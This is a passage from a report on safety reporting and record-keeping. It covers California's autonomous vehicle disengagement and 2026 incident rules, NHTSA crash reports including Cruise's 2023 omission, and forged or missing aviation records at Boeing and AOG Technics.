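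A disengagement can itself be dangerous. In October 2021 a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign. According to the California State Assembly, federal investigators traced the crash to a harmless rounding discrepancy, which the software wrongly treated as an error in the car's location. The system shut down, and the car crashed within 2.5 seconds. Under section 227.50, that shutdown counted as one disengagement, as would a driver braking slightly early behind a van.

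### The companies' objections and the case for disclosure

Waymo and Cruise publicly criticized the reports. When the 2019 figures came out, Waymo said the disengagement metric gave no relevant insight into what its system could do or how it differed from others. Kyle Vogt, Cruise's founder, called the reports "woefully inadequate for most uses beyond those of the DMV" and said it was a myth that they showed whether a car was ready for commercial service. He suggested reviewing large amounts of raw video instead.

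Waymo and Cruise had the two best rates among the leading test programs that year, so their objections were not excuses for poor results. Aurora had a poor rate, but its chief executive, Chris Urmson, raised a more serious objection. He told Claims Journal that measuring companies by their disengagements would "create this kind of odd incentive", because test drivers would feel pressure when deciding what to do. If a driver hesitates to take over because it would hurt the company's figures, testing becomes more dangerous. That would be displacement, as when truckers who could no longer falsify their hours drove faster. Urmson was describing a risk, though, and drivers started 80% of disengagements, which suggests that many were still willing to intervene.

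The DMV largely agreed with critics that people were misusing the figures. A spokesman said the reports were not meant for comparing companies, which had different goals and tested in different ways and places. But the DMV continued to publish the figures in a standard format that made comparison easy.

Jim McPherson, a lawyer who specializes in self-driving cars, thought that some of the companies' objections were valid and others disingenuous. The companies complained that a bare number lacked context, but they were responsible for supplying that context, and he thought they did not explain the disengagements adequately. The templates that Ward later found support McPherson's view. Pete Kelly, an automotive analyst, wanted policymakers to specify when a driver should take over and to require fuller descriptions of what the car had done. Both criticisms support improving the reports rather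 than reducing their number.

There were also few alternatives to the disengagement reports. In early 2020 Claims Journal called them the only standardized measure of the technology available to the American public. When driverless cars later began stopping in traffic and blocking streets in California, companies were not required to report it, and according to the California State Assembly, the DMV learned of these incidents only through social media and the news. San Francisco's transportation authority had a record of 911 calls about the stops, but it thought they covered only a fraction of the total, because most of the reported stops happened late at night and many people would not think to call 911 about a stationary car.

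Disengagement reports can serve the public interest even if disengagement rates don't measure safety well. Even a poor report gives the regulator a list of events to ask about, and a company that has to file one must keep some record of what happened.

### Monitoring data and comparisons

In a September 2026 paper, Lin and colleagues extend the familiar complaint about disengagement reports to AI in general. Companies and regulators collect data on systems in use to monitor them, investigate failures or comply with a rule. Other people then treat the data as if it were designed to compare systems. Lin and colleagues argue that data can be accurate and useful for its original purpose and still not support the comparison.

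It describes several ways in which the comparison can fail, and most of them apply to the claim that Waymo's cars were safer than Aurora's in 2019:

- **The event may not represent the ability in question.** A disengagement shows that a human took over or the software gave up. The claim is about how safely the car would drive by itself.
- **The systems may have had different opportunities to fail.** A rate per mile adjusts for distance, but a mile with ten junctions offers more chances to fail than a mile of empty road.
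- **The conditions may differ.** A result from suburban streets applies to suburban streets.
- **The companies may have captured different events.** Each company decided which takeovers safety had required.

The fourth problem leads to what the paper calls a tension between access and independence. The company that operates a system has the best data about it and the strongest interest in the result. A serious evaluation is often impossible without the company, so the paper recommends openness about definitions and methods, controlled access for outsiders, and independent attempts to repeat the analysis. Coglianese and Lazer had identified the same difficulty in food and chemical safety.

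The paper's main proposal is an "evaluation contract". Before using operational data to compare systems, an evaluator would state which ability the claim concerns, which outcome represents it, how much opportunity each system had to fail, under what conditions, how the data were produced and what the comparison is against. The evaluator should start from the claim and then look for suitable data. People comparing disengagements started from the DMV's figures instead, because the figures were available and people wanted a ranking.

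Severe crashes are so rare that, according to research the paper cites, demonstrating a difference in safety takes hundreds of millions of miles. All the companies testing in California together drove about 9 million miles in the year to November 2025. Disengagements were an attractive substitute for crashes as a measure of safety because they happened often enough to count.

Lin and colleagues fairly acknowledge that California's reports provided useful information about testing, and they repeat the DMV's warning against comparing companies. But they argue for their position without testing it. They do not calculate safety rates, compare companies or try the contract on real data. They also leave open how well the contract would work for other kinds of AI. A regulator would still have to decide how similar two companies' routes must be before a comparison is valid, and who should check the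 answer.

### The rules of April 28, 2026

The California DMV began revising its rules in 2024. The version it formally proposed in April 2025 still included disengagement reporting. Companies collectively opposed expanding it, arguing that other measures were more closely connected to safety. The DMV came to agree. Its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*, from December 2025, supports replacing disengagements with a narrower measure that commenters had recommended. In its final explanation, the DMV wrote that it had removed disengagement reporting because it "did not provide meaningful safety insights".

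The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the adoption of the new rules on April 28. The rules require companies to report three kinds of event instead of disengagements, along with the miles they drive.

| Event | What counts | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| System failure | A human driver takes over because a malfunction stops the system from driving reliably | Testing and deployment with a driver |
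| Immobilization | A driverless car stops in a traffic lane, cannot continue, and a person has to retrieve it or drive it, on the spot or remotely | Driverless testing and deployment |
| Hard braking | The car slows by at least 3 meters per second, braking harder than 5 meters per second squared for at least half a second, where the speed limit is 35 mph or more | Testing only |

The new reports are more detailed than the old ones. During testing, companies must report system failures and mileage monthly instead of yearly. For each system failure, they must give the time, the coordinates and a cause, such as a software fault, a hardware fault or the weather. For each immobilization, they must state how long the car was stuck and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or stopped on railroad tracks. All the new reports except those on hard braking also cover deployment, so they include the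 commercial services that the old ones missed.

The companies also won concessions. The DMV dropped a plan to make them explain what contributed to each hard-braking event, because that would have required staff to review the events by hand. It can still ask a company for more information about a particular incident and suspend its permit if it does not respond. The DMV therefore has a way to get from the derived report to the source records if it knows which incident to ask about.

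Companies still have to use judgment, especially about what counts as a system failure. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* defines a failure as a malfunction that prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the driving "on a sustained basis", and includes cases where its performance is "degraded or inhibited". A camera that stops working clearly qualifies. It is less clear whether a car has malfunctioned if all its equipment works but it misjudges a cyclist's speed once and the driver has to swerve.

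In the invented fleet, the software detected 14 failures in California, a rate of 0.23 per 1,000 miles. Drivers also took over 22 times because the car was doing something dangerous. If the company classes all 22 takeovers as malfunctions too, the rate is 0.60. The new definition excludes the routine takeovers that made the old figures noisy, but the company decides why the driver took over.

Immobilizations are easier to identify, since other people can see a car blocking a lane. But the definition requires a person to retrieve or drive the car. Waymo and other companies also use remote assistants, who advise a stranded car without driving it. A car that blocks a junction for ten minutes and then leaves after such advice would apparently not count. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out the traffic signals, and Waymo's cars stopped in the street. The California State Assembly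 uses this as an example of immobilization, but adds that the cars eventually completed their trips. Any that did so without a human driving them would seem to fall outside the definition.

The hard-braking measure requires the least judgment because a computer can apply the thresholds to the car's own data. But it counts good and bad braking alike. A sharp stop produces a report whether it was for a child or a shadow, and the company identifies the object only as the car perceived it. The 35 mph threshold also excludes slower city streets. The DMV chose it because unexpected braking is more likely to cause a collision on faster roads, and because reports of harmless braking could mislead the public. A company could reduce its count by making its cars brake more gently, which would be an improvement only if they still stopped in time.

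The system therefore depends partly on evidence from other people. The new rules also let police officers issue notices when a self-driving car breaks a traffic law, and they require crash reports in the federal format. Those reports matter more since Cruise gave a misleading account of a crash in 2023.

Companies had to start filing the new reports 120 days after the rules took effect. If the rules took effect when the DMV adopted them, that period ended on August 26, 2026. The rules also allow driverless heavy trucks. *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a May note from the law firm Covington, reported that the Teamsters union had vowed to challenge the rules and that some state and federal politicians had promised to overturn them.

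Lin and colleagues point out that anyone comparing the periods before and after the change has to allow for the new definitions. A company's takeovers will probably appear to fall between its last disengagement report and its first system-failure reports, even if its cars drive exactly as before.

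## Crash reports by robotaxi companies and the return of police notices, 2021 to 2026

A crash is easier to identify than a disengagement, because it usually leaves damage, injuries or witnesses. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that regulates vehicle safety, has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. But the companies write these reports themselves, and in October 2023 Cruise omitted the worst part of a crash from its report. California has since given police officers a way to report what they see driverless cars do.

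### The federal crash-reporting order

NHTSA issued its Standing General Order in June 2021 to help it find safety defects. Until then it had few timely sources of crash information, and these varied between manufacturers, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2023). The order binds many named carmakers, suppliers and robotaxi operators. It covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving at least some of the time, and driver-assistance systems, which steer and control speed while a human stays fully engaged.

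The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on June 16, 2025. Companies must report a crash within five days if someone died or went to hospital, an air bag went off, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other person outside a car. For vehicles with an automated driving system, the five-day deadline also covers crashes after which any vehicle needed towing. Companies must report less serious crashes of these vehicles by the 15th of the following month.

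The order is harder to evade through narrow definitions than California's disengagement rule was. A crash counts if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, so a last-moment handover of control doesn't exempt the company from reporting. A robotaxi also counts as involved in a crash if it brakes suddenly and makes two other cars collide, even if nothing touches it. The time limit for reporting starts when the company receives any information about the crash, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it hasn't verified the facts.

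Operators still have to use some judgment in the monthly reports. If another driver hits a stopped robotaxi and does $800 of damage, the operator doesn't have to report the crash, but it does if the robotaxi hits the other car. If the damage is above $1,000, the operator must report the crash in either case. It therefore has to estimate the damage, and has a reason to estimate low when another driver hit its car.

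The 2025 amendment introduced the $1,000 threshold and lengthened the main deadline. Companies previously had to report a serious crash within one day and update the report after ten. Now they update it only when they learn something materially new. The law firm Sidley judged in *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* that the amendment significantly eased some duties but kept the basic structure. The order runs for three years from April 2025, but Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements* describes a plan to make the requirements permanent.

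NHTSA publishes the reports, but companies can ask it to withhold three items as confidential business information:

- the name or version of the automation system;
- whether the car was operating within the conditions its makers designed it for;
- the narrative, meaning the written description of what happened.

A company that wants part of the narrative withheld must bracket the words and justify the request in a separate letter, and NHTSA can refuse. The narrative is the part of the report that matters most to outsiders, because they can compare it with a police report or a witness's video. Without it, they are left with fields such as damage and injury severity. NHTSA also warns that several companies may report the same crash and give different details, so adding up the reports can count a crash more than once.

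### A crash in San Francisco

On the evening of October 2, 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman crossing a street in downtown San Francisco against the signal. The driver fled. The impact threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car, which ran over her and stopped. The car's software did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

There are two detailed accounts of what Cruise did next. One is *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, a statement by the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California. The other is a review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Cruise (2024) commissioned the review with its parent, General Motors, and filed it with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services in the state. The lawyers examined more than 205,000 documents and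 interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors.

The car recorded the crash accurately. Its cameras captured the dragging, and the full 45-second video combined nine views. The first clip available to staff was 14 seconds long and ended before the dragging, but by morning the company knew what had happened.

| Time on October 3, 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 3:45 a.m. | A Cruise director tells colleagues in a group chat that the car moved with the pedestrian underneath |
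| 6:28 a.m. | Staff receive a link to the full video |
| 10:30 a.m. | Cruise meets NHTSA by video call |
| 11:30 a.m. | Cruise meets the California DMV |
| 1:40 p.m. | Cruise sends NHTSA the full video |
| 2:37 p.m. | Cruise files its first written report to NHTSA, without the dragging |

More than 100 employees had been told about the dragging before the meetings with regulators. In notes from the preparation meeting for the NHTSA call, a company lawyer called the car's second movement the "biggest issue candidly". Staff wrote an answer in case NHTSA asked about it, but planned to show the video and wait for questions.

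NHTSA did not see enough of the video to ask about the dragging, because the presenter's internet connection kept failing and at one point he paused the video just after the initial impact, took questions and never restarted it. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. A lawyer who had been on the call told a colleague that the call had gone "as well as it could" and that the video had cut out before the car moved again.

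Accounts differ on whether Cruise showed the DMV the full video at that meeting. All but one of the Cruise employees present said they had, though with connection problems. The other employee agreed with the DMV that they had not. A forensic examination of the presenter's computer could not resolve the dispute. The DMV said it learned about the dragging from another government agency.

### How the written reports left out the dragging

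NHTSA asked on its form for "a written description of the pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". Cruise had a paralegal draft it, and he told the reviewers that he had not known about the dragging. He sent his draft to two company lawyers who did know, since both had been on the call with NHTSA that morning. Cruise then changed the draft to describe the Nissan as "deflecting" the pedestrian in front of the Cruise car instead of "launching" her, but nobody discussed adding the dragging.

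A week later the paralegal had to file the ten-day update. He asked colleagues whether there was any news about the crash, particularly the pedestrian's condition, and one replied, "Unfortunately no". That colleague later said he had meant only her condition, but the paralegal took the reply to cover both and told NHTSA that there were no updates. That was arguably true, since Cruise had known about the dragging before it filed the first report. But the update repeated the original narrative, and so again omitted the dragging.

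On October 13 an NHTSA official told Cruise that the agency had learned of the dragging only from the copy of the video it received after the call. Three days later the agency opened an investigation into how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians. It covered four incidents, two of which the agency knew about only from social media. Cruise corrected the account on November 3, in its 30-day report, after General Motors pressed it and its chief legal officer got involved.

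California's crash reporting also had a gap. The state's crash form asked for a narrative, but Cruise understood it to apply only to cars on testing permits. The car in this crash was running under a deployment permit, so Cruise sent the state an insurance form that had no space for a description. The federal report was therefore the only written account of the crash that Cruise believed it had to give any regulator at the time.

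### The evidence on intent

Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish that anyone at Cruise intended to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgment and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials. Executives had become preoccupied with correcting early news stories that wrongly suggested the Cruise car caused the crash.

Several facts support that conclusion. Staff chose to show NHTSA the full video because they did not want anyone to accuse them of hiding something. On the same day, they played it without interruption to San Francisco's police, fire and transport agencies and discussed the dragging with them. They gave NHTSA the full video almost an hour before filing a report that the video contradicted, which makes it unlikely that they meant to conceal the dragging from that agency.

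But the company knew which fact mattered most and that NHTSA had not seen it, and then left it out of a form that asked for it. After the call, staff marked the question about the car's second movement as not discussed. The review was also limited because Cruise and General Motors were the law firm's clients, and its lawyers did not interview any of the regulators who said Cruise had misled them.

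Ten months later, Cruise admitted to the more serious version in an agreement with prosecutors, accepting responsibility for providing a false record with the intent to impede, obstruct or influence NHTSA's investigation. The admission was part of a bargain, so no court tested whether particular employees had that intent. The admission is still hard to reconcile with the review, and it is stronger evidence because Cruise was conceding a crime.

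Some Cruise employees said they thought the narrative had to cover only the collision, a defense much like the one that worked for the aviation repair shop AeroBearings in 2019. But NHTSA had asked for "post-crash" details, which made their explanation much less believable, and Quinn Emanuel rejected it.

### What the omission cost Cruise

Four authorities acted against the company, each on somewhat different grounds.

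| Authority | Sanction | Ground |
|---|---|---|
| California DMV, October 2023 | Suspension of Cruise's permit for driverless cars | Included failing to disclose the second movement at the October 3 meeting |
| California Public Utilities Commission, June 2024 | $112,500 penalty | A case over incomplete information and misleading public comments about its dealings with the commission |
| NHTSA, September 2024 | $1.5 million civil penalty under a consent order | Crash reports that left out the dragging |
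| Federal prosecutors, November 2024 | $500,000 criminal fine | Providing a false record to influence a federal investigation |

The criminal fine came with a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors file a charge but do not pursue it if the company keeps to the terms. For three years, Cruise had to cooperate with investigators, run a safety compliance program and report on it annually. Prosecutors gave Cruise credit for publishing the review and for the departure of the employees it had identified as responsible.

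The 2025 order caps penalties at $27,874 per violation per day and about $139 million for a related series of violations. If each of Cruise's two incomplete reports counts as one violation until the correction on November 3, the first lasted 31 days and the second 24. At the 2025 rate, the daily cap would then have limited NHTSA's penalty to 55 × $27,874, or about $1.53 million, far below the $139 million maximum. The agency may have counted the violations differently. A daily penalty gives a company a reason to correct a bad report quickly.

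The three payments came to about $2.1 million. The suspension almost certainly cost Cruise far more, because it stopped the driverless service in the company's home state, and mass layoffs and a change of management followed. In the deterrence model, *P*, the penalty for falsifying, has to include the loss of the permit. For a company that needs a regulator's permission to operate, that loss can be much larger than any fine. It also falls on the company itself, unlike the revocation of a mechanic's certificate.

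The chance of exposure, *d*, was unusually high in this case because the crash was the most severe in Cruise's history, emergency crews found the woman under the car, and NHTSA asked for the video within hours. A minor collision on an empty street would have had no such witnesses, and NHTSA would have had little reason to request the source record, even if the company's narrative left something out.

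### Tesla's late reports

A crash report can also arrive too late to be useful. In August 2025 NHTSA opened an audit query into whether Tesla had met its reporting duties, after finding that the company had reported many crashes several months or more after they happened. Tesla had to report each crash within one or five days of receiving notice of it. Claims Journal (2025) reported that Tesla blamed a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

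That may be true. The order's reporting deadline depends on when a company learns of a crash, so if Tesla's systems failed to pass on the data, some late reports might not have broken the rule. But the definition of notice also includes customer complaints, lawsuits and news stories, so a data fault excuses a delay only if none of those reached the company first. NHTSA cannot judge this from the crash reports alone. It began a formal request for information with a letter to Tesla dated September 25, *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), and wrote again on October 10. It is unclear whether the agency has reached a conclusion.

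Late reports are the easiest reporting failure for a regulator to notice, because NHTSA can compare the crash date in a report with the date it received the report. If a company never reports a crash, NHTSA needs independent evidence to find it, such as a police report, an insurance claim or a bystander's video.

### A notice from the police

Until recently, police in California had no good way to deal with a moving violation by a driverless car, because a traffic ticket goes to a driver. Parking tickets were easier, and *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a Waymo car driving around San Francisco with one still stuck to its windshield.

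This changed on July 1, 2026, when a California law, Assembly Bill 1777, began allowing officers to cite the manufacturer with a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" (Asperin, 2026, *California's 'robotaxi crackdown'*). An officer who sees a driverless car run a red light, for example, can issue a notice to the company, which then has 72 hours to respond to the DMV. The DMV can use the information to decide whether to restrict the company's permit. The law also allows emergency officials to order a company to keep its fleet out of an area, such as the streets around a fire.

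Police notices bring behavior policing back into a system that had depended heavily on companies' own records. An officer sees what the car did but not why, while the company has sensor data that could explain it but might never have reported the event. A notice gives the DMV a time, a place and an alleged violation, so the agency knows which data to request and can check the company's explanation against the officer's account.

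A notice for a robotaxi may also be more informative than a ticket for a human driver, which is little evidence of how other drivers behave. Cars running the same software are likely to make the same mistake in the same situation, so a single notice can be evidence of a fault in the whole fleet.

Officers will still miss most violations, especially at night and on quiet streets. A notice is only an allegation, and the officer may have misread what happened. Notice counts would be as poor a way to compare companies as disengagement rates were, because they also depend on how closely the police watch each company's cars.

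### The freeway restriction of November 2026

On November 11, 2026, the DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". It is not clear whether the new notices played a part. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, describes the two incidents behind the decision. Three Waymo cars had driven into an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. Another had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280 in San Francisco, and a driver's video of it, which Maxwell dates to November 10, spread on social media.

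The DMV said cars had kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrective measures. The restriction applies to both Waymo's deployment permit and its driverless testing permit, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo also paused freeway rides in its other markets, and that this was its second halt to freeway service in California that year.

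Waymo pointed out that the incidents at the construction site caused no injuries or collisions. That also means they would not have required a federal crash report. They might not have appeared in California's new reports either, because a driverless car that enters a closed lane and keeps moving has neither stopped in traffic nor handed control to a human driver. A regulator that relied only on the federal and California reports could have missed the conduct that led to the restriction.

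Cities will get a more direct power in 2028. IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026) describes Senate Bill 1246, which allows local penalties of up to $10,000 when a robotaxi obstructs emergency responders for more than 30 minutes. Firefighters waiting for a car to move can time the delay themselves, so the city will not have to rely on the operator's log.

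## Missing and forged aviation records, 2019 to 2026

Airlines and regulators can't watch every step of building an aircraft, so they rely on records from the companies that make the planes and sell the parts. Since 2019, some of those records have been missing or forged. Boeing staff opened a panel on a 737 without creating the record that would have triggered an inspection, and the panel's four bolts were not put back. Boeing reported that workers at another plant had falsified inspection records for its 787. A parts dealer working from home in Surrey, England, forged the certificates for more than 60,000 engine parts.

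### The door plug with no removal record

On January 5, 2024, a panel about 29 inches wide and 59 inches high blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737-9 as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. Eight people had minor injuries, and the plane landed safely. The panel was a door plug, which fills an opening in the fuselage that some airlines use for an extra exit. Four bolts keep it from sliding up and out of its fittings. The NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) concluded that all four were missing when Boeing delivered the plane.

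Spirit AeroSystems, which built the fuselage, had fitted the plug and its bolts in Kansas in July 2023. The fuselage reached Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, on August 31, and the next day Boeing staff found five faulty rivets beside the plug. Spirit had to replace the rivets, but only Boeing staff could open the plug to let Spirit's mechanics reach them.

Boeing's instructions required a removal record whenever someone disturbed a part that inspectors had already accepted. Creating the record cancelled the earlier acceptance. The record listed the steps for restoring the part and who had to sign for them, with a final signature from quality assurance. Nobody created a record for the plug, where the steps would have included refitting the bolts.

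| September 2023 | What happened | How investigators know |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | Boeing staff find the faulty rivets | Production records |
| 6th | A Spirit mechanic records the rivets as replaced, and a Boeing inspector finds them "just painted over" | Production records |
| 17th | Managers discuss opening the plug, and a note says a removal record must come first | Message log |
| 18th | The door manager reports that a mechanic is opening it | Message log |
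| 19th | Someone closes the plug without its bolts | A photo in a text message |
| 20th | An inspector signs off the area | Production records |

The one member of the 24-person door team who usually opened plugs was on leave on September 18 and 19. Only the door team was allowed to close a plug, and none of its members were on duty when someone closed this one. The instruction on removals was more than 50 pages long and contained more exceptions than directions about when a record was needed, so a worker could easily have concluded that this job did not need one.

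Wall panels already covered the plug when the inspector signed on September 20. She told the NTSB that signing did not involve looking at the plane. She had confirmed that every step of the rivet work had a signature.

Investigators reconstructed the timeline from messages, timecards, badge logs and the photo, but they never learned who opened or closed the plug. The badge logs showed that the door manager and four members of his team were at the fuselage on the morning of September 18, but not what they did there. Nobody who gave a statement or interview admitted to knowing who had done the work. Boeing's security footage might have shown who did it, but the company kept footage for only 30 days.

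### Why audits did not find it

An auditor usually picks a record and checks whether it is complete and correct. This plane's file contained an accurate entry for fitting the bolts in July and a signed order for replacing the rivets in September, and the two were consistent. An auditor could have noticed that something was missing either by knowing that nobody could replace those rivets without opening the plug, or by comparing the file with the message log. But the log was not an official production record, and an auditor would have had little reason to read it unless they already suspected a problem with this plug.

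A search of removal records in January 2024 found 62 documented cases of staff opening or removing a plug since 2018, on 28 planes, but it could not count undocumented cases. Physical inspections gave better evidence about the bolts. After the accident, the FAA grounded 171 planes of the same model until someone had checked their plugs, and every plane inspected had its bolts. Missing bolts were therefore rare, although workers may have opened other plugs without a record and closed them properly.

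The FAA carried out 76 audits at Renton in the year to September 2023 and alleged 68 violations, none of which cited the removal instruction. The agency already knew that staff had trouble following the instruction, because it had come up in 16 compliance cases between 2018 and 2023. Boeing had disclosed nine of those cases itself and had revised the instruction 11 times in ten years. The NTSB found that the FAA's systems could not connect such recurring problems, and noted that the agency normally destroyed enforcement records five years after closing a case. Even if auditors could not have found this omission, the history gave them a reason to inspect planes as well as paperwork.

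Boeing paid a $3.1 million fine in January 2026 for violations that included some connected with the door plug, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Boeing paid US$3.1 million fine to FAA over widespread safety violations* (2026). The FAA also found that an employee had pressed a colleague, who performed checks on the agency's behalf, to approve a 737 MAX that the colleague had decided did not meet the standards. Senator Richard Blumenthal called the fine inadequate and said Boeing could absorb such sums as a cost of doing business. A larger fine might make managers take record-keeping more seriously, but it would do little to prevent omissions by a worker who did not realize that the job required a record.

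### The 787 tests

In April 2024 a worker at Boeing's South Carolina plant noticed an "irregularity" in a required test where the 787's wings join its body, and told a manager. Boeing investigated and reported to the FAA that workers had falsified inspection records on certain planes, apparently by recording tests as complete without doing them, according to Fortune (2024). Boeing said its engineers had found no immediate danger to planes in flight.

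The tests checked bonding and grounding, the electrical connections that give lightning and static a safe path through the structure. If a test was skipped, nobody knew whether the connection was sound. A reader of the file would have had no reason to suspect this, because the entry looked the same as one for a completed test. With the door plug, an expert could at least have noticed that a record was missing.

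The FAA opened an investigation into whether Boeing had completed the inspections and whether employees had falsified records. Michigan Public (2024) reported that Boeing was reinspecting every 787 still in production and had to produce a plan for those already in service. It is unclear whether the investigation led to any finding against Boeing or its workers. The published grounds for the $3.1 million fine do not include the 787 tests.

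The FAA said Boeing had come forward voluntarily. That could affect the outcome, because the agency's disclosure program spares a company enforcement action if it promptly reports a violation and fixes the cause. The program resembles the reduced fine for confession in the deterrence model. It gives companies a reason to listen to workers who report colleagues, but it may also keep the public from ever learning what investigators established.

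In February 2026, in *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes*, the FAA proposed checks on 787s whose fuel-tank sealant had not received its required inspections during production. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Orders 787 Inspections Over Missing Boeing Records*, reports that the final directive, issued on November 2, covers planes for which Boeing had no documents confirming the inspections. Poor sealant could allow lightning to ignite fuel vapor. No published source connects the sealant problem to the 2024 tests, and nobody has alleged that workers falsified the sealant records.

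When an inspection record can't be trusted, the remedy is to repeat the inspection. The FAA expects this to take about 34 hours and cost $2,890 per plane, or $173,400 for the 60 American planes affected, before any repairs. The cost is low because inspectors can still reach the sealant and test how well it sticks. They could not repeat an inspection that required seeing a part before workers enclosed it.

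In July 2026, between the proposal and the final directive, the FAA let Boeing resume issuing airworthiness certificates for its own new 737 MAX and 787 planes. *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications* (Walsh, 2026) reports that the decision followed an eight-month review. The agency again relies on Boeing employees to decide whether each new plane conforms to its design, so it is important that managers do not press them to sign.

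### Forged certificates at AOG Technics

An airline usually cannot tell by looking whether an engine part is genuine, so it relies on an authorised release certificate. In this certificate, an approved manufacturer or repair shop identifies the part, states its condition and certifies that it is fit to install. Without a valid certificate, even a physically sound part is not airworthy, because nobody can show that it conforms to the approved design.

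Jose Alejandro Zamora Yrala ran AOG Technics, a British parts dealer, from his home. Between January 2019 and July 2023 the company sold more than 60,000 engine parts with forged certificates, according to the Serious Fraud Office's *SFO secures 4-year prison sentence for aircraft parts fraud*. Most were for the CFM56, the world's most widely used commercial aircraft engine. Zamora altered genuine certificates on his computer and made false shipping documents to suggest he had bought the parts directly from manufacturers such as Safran. He also invented sales and quality managers, whose names appeared on emails and documents.

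Aviation Week's *UK Serious Fraud Office Secures Conviction In AOG Technics Case* reports that many of the parts were second-hand and that the forged papers misstated their origin and status. The deception matters most for parts that wear out, because a buyer who thinks a used part is new may leave it in an engine for too long. Customers included airlines, repair shops and other parts suppliers, so a false certificate could pass through several businesses that each trusted the one before.

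The scheme lasted more than four years. It ended after one airline asked Safran whether a certificate was authentic and Safran said it was fake. Regulators in Britain, the United States and the European Union then issued alerts covering everything AOG had sold, and airlines around the world grounded planes.

The forgery was easy to expose because Safran knew what it had certified, and Zamora could not alter that. Checking AOG's shipping papers would not have exposed it, since he had forged those too. Surprisingly, no earlier query stopped him. Low prices may be part of the reason. The forged sales came to £6.9 million, or about £115 a part, and customers bought many of the parts in bulk. Few buyers would write to the manufacturer about each part at that price if the paperwork looked normal.

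The Serious Fraud Office put the losses to airlines and manufacturers at more than £39.3 million, nearly six times what customers had paid for the parts. The office counted parts, and its figures cannot be converted into a number of engines because one engine may have received dozens of AOG's parts and some parts may never have left a warehouse.

Zamora pleaded guilty to fraudulent trading in December 2025, and in February 2026 a London court sentenced him to four years and eight months in prison. Prosecutors had a far easier task than in the American cases against SabreTech's mechanics, who a jury thought had made honest mistakes. Zamora had altered another company's certificate and invented a quality manager to sign the emails, which would be hard to explain as a misunderstanding.

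### The FAA's attempt at a single rule

American rules on false aviation records are inconsistent. The FAA wrote the first in 1965, after finding that it could not act against people who cheated on its written tests, and added others piecemeal until 2021. The rule for airlines prohibits known omissions, while the general maintenance rule mentions only false entries, copies and alterations. The rules for commuter and charter operators do not ban falsification, and neither do the rules for aircraft registration, although people have falsified registration applications.

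In February 2024 the FAA proposed to replace most of these rules with a single rule. *Falsification, Reproduction, Alteration, Omission, or Incorrect Statements* (2024) would apply to documents in any format, including electronic records and bar codes. It would prohibit forged or fraudulently altered documents and the knowing omission of a material fact. It would also cover three kinds of incorrect statement, which differ in what the FAA must prove.

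| Statement | What the FAA has to prove |
|---|---|
| Incorrect | It was wrong about something material |
| Intentionally false | The same, and the person knew it was wrong |
| Fraudulent | All of that, plus an intent to deceive and someone acting on the statement |

Most people in the industry already had to avoid intentional falsehoods. The controversial part was proposed section 3.405, which would let the FAA act against people who unknowingly made a material error or omission. Misunderstanding the form, the defense that worked for AeroBearings in 2019, would not work against a charge of making an incorrect statement.

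The Aeronautical Repair Station Association (ARSA) and four other trade groups supported a single rule on deliberate falsification but opposed section 3.405. ARSA's *Focusing on Falsification in FAA Proposal* explains that the FAA could use the section against a mechanic's certificate because of an unknowing error, which other critics called an "honest mistake". The groups argued that existing maintenance rules already let the agency deal with wrong entries. If an entry was wrong because the work was bad, the FAA could also act on the work.

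The FAA argued that it and others base safety decisions on these records, so they need the information to be complete and accurate. A mechanic who reads a wrong figure may make a dangerous decision whether or not the person who wrote it was lying. The agency also pointed to existing rules on incorrect information for flight simulators, pilots' medical certificates and training centers.

ARSA replied that in those examples the FAA had granted an approval because of the wrong information, so it had a reason to withdraw the approval. For instance, if a pilot unknowingly gives a wrong answer on a medical form, the FAA can withdraw the medical certificate that depended on it, but the rule does not let the FAA withdraw the pilot's other certificates. A mechanic's license, by contrast, was not issued because of a logbook entry the mechanic made later. The groups therefore wanted section 3.405 to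 cover only certificates that the FAA had issued based on the wrong information.

That seems a sensible limit. The Spirit mechanic who recorded the 737's rivets as replaced said he had confused the plane with another he was working on that day. If he was telling the truth, his entry was a material error, but the threat of losing a license would not have prevented it and might have made him less willing to explain it. The Boeing inspector caught the error by looking at the rivets. The FAA is reasonably concerned about accuracy, but it can require a correction or more training without treating someone who made a mistake much like someone who lied.

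The FAA does not appear to have finalized the rule by December 2026. The rule would have helped little with the door plug anyway, because its ban on omissions covers facts that someone knowingly leaves out of a document. Nobody created a record of the plug's removal at all, and investigators could not identify the worker who should have.

### What digital signatures would change

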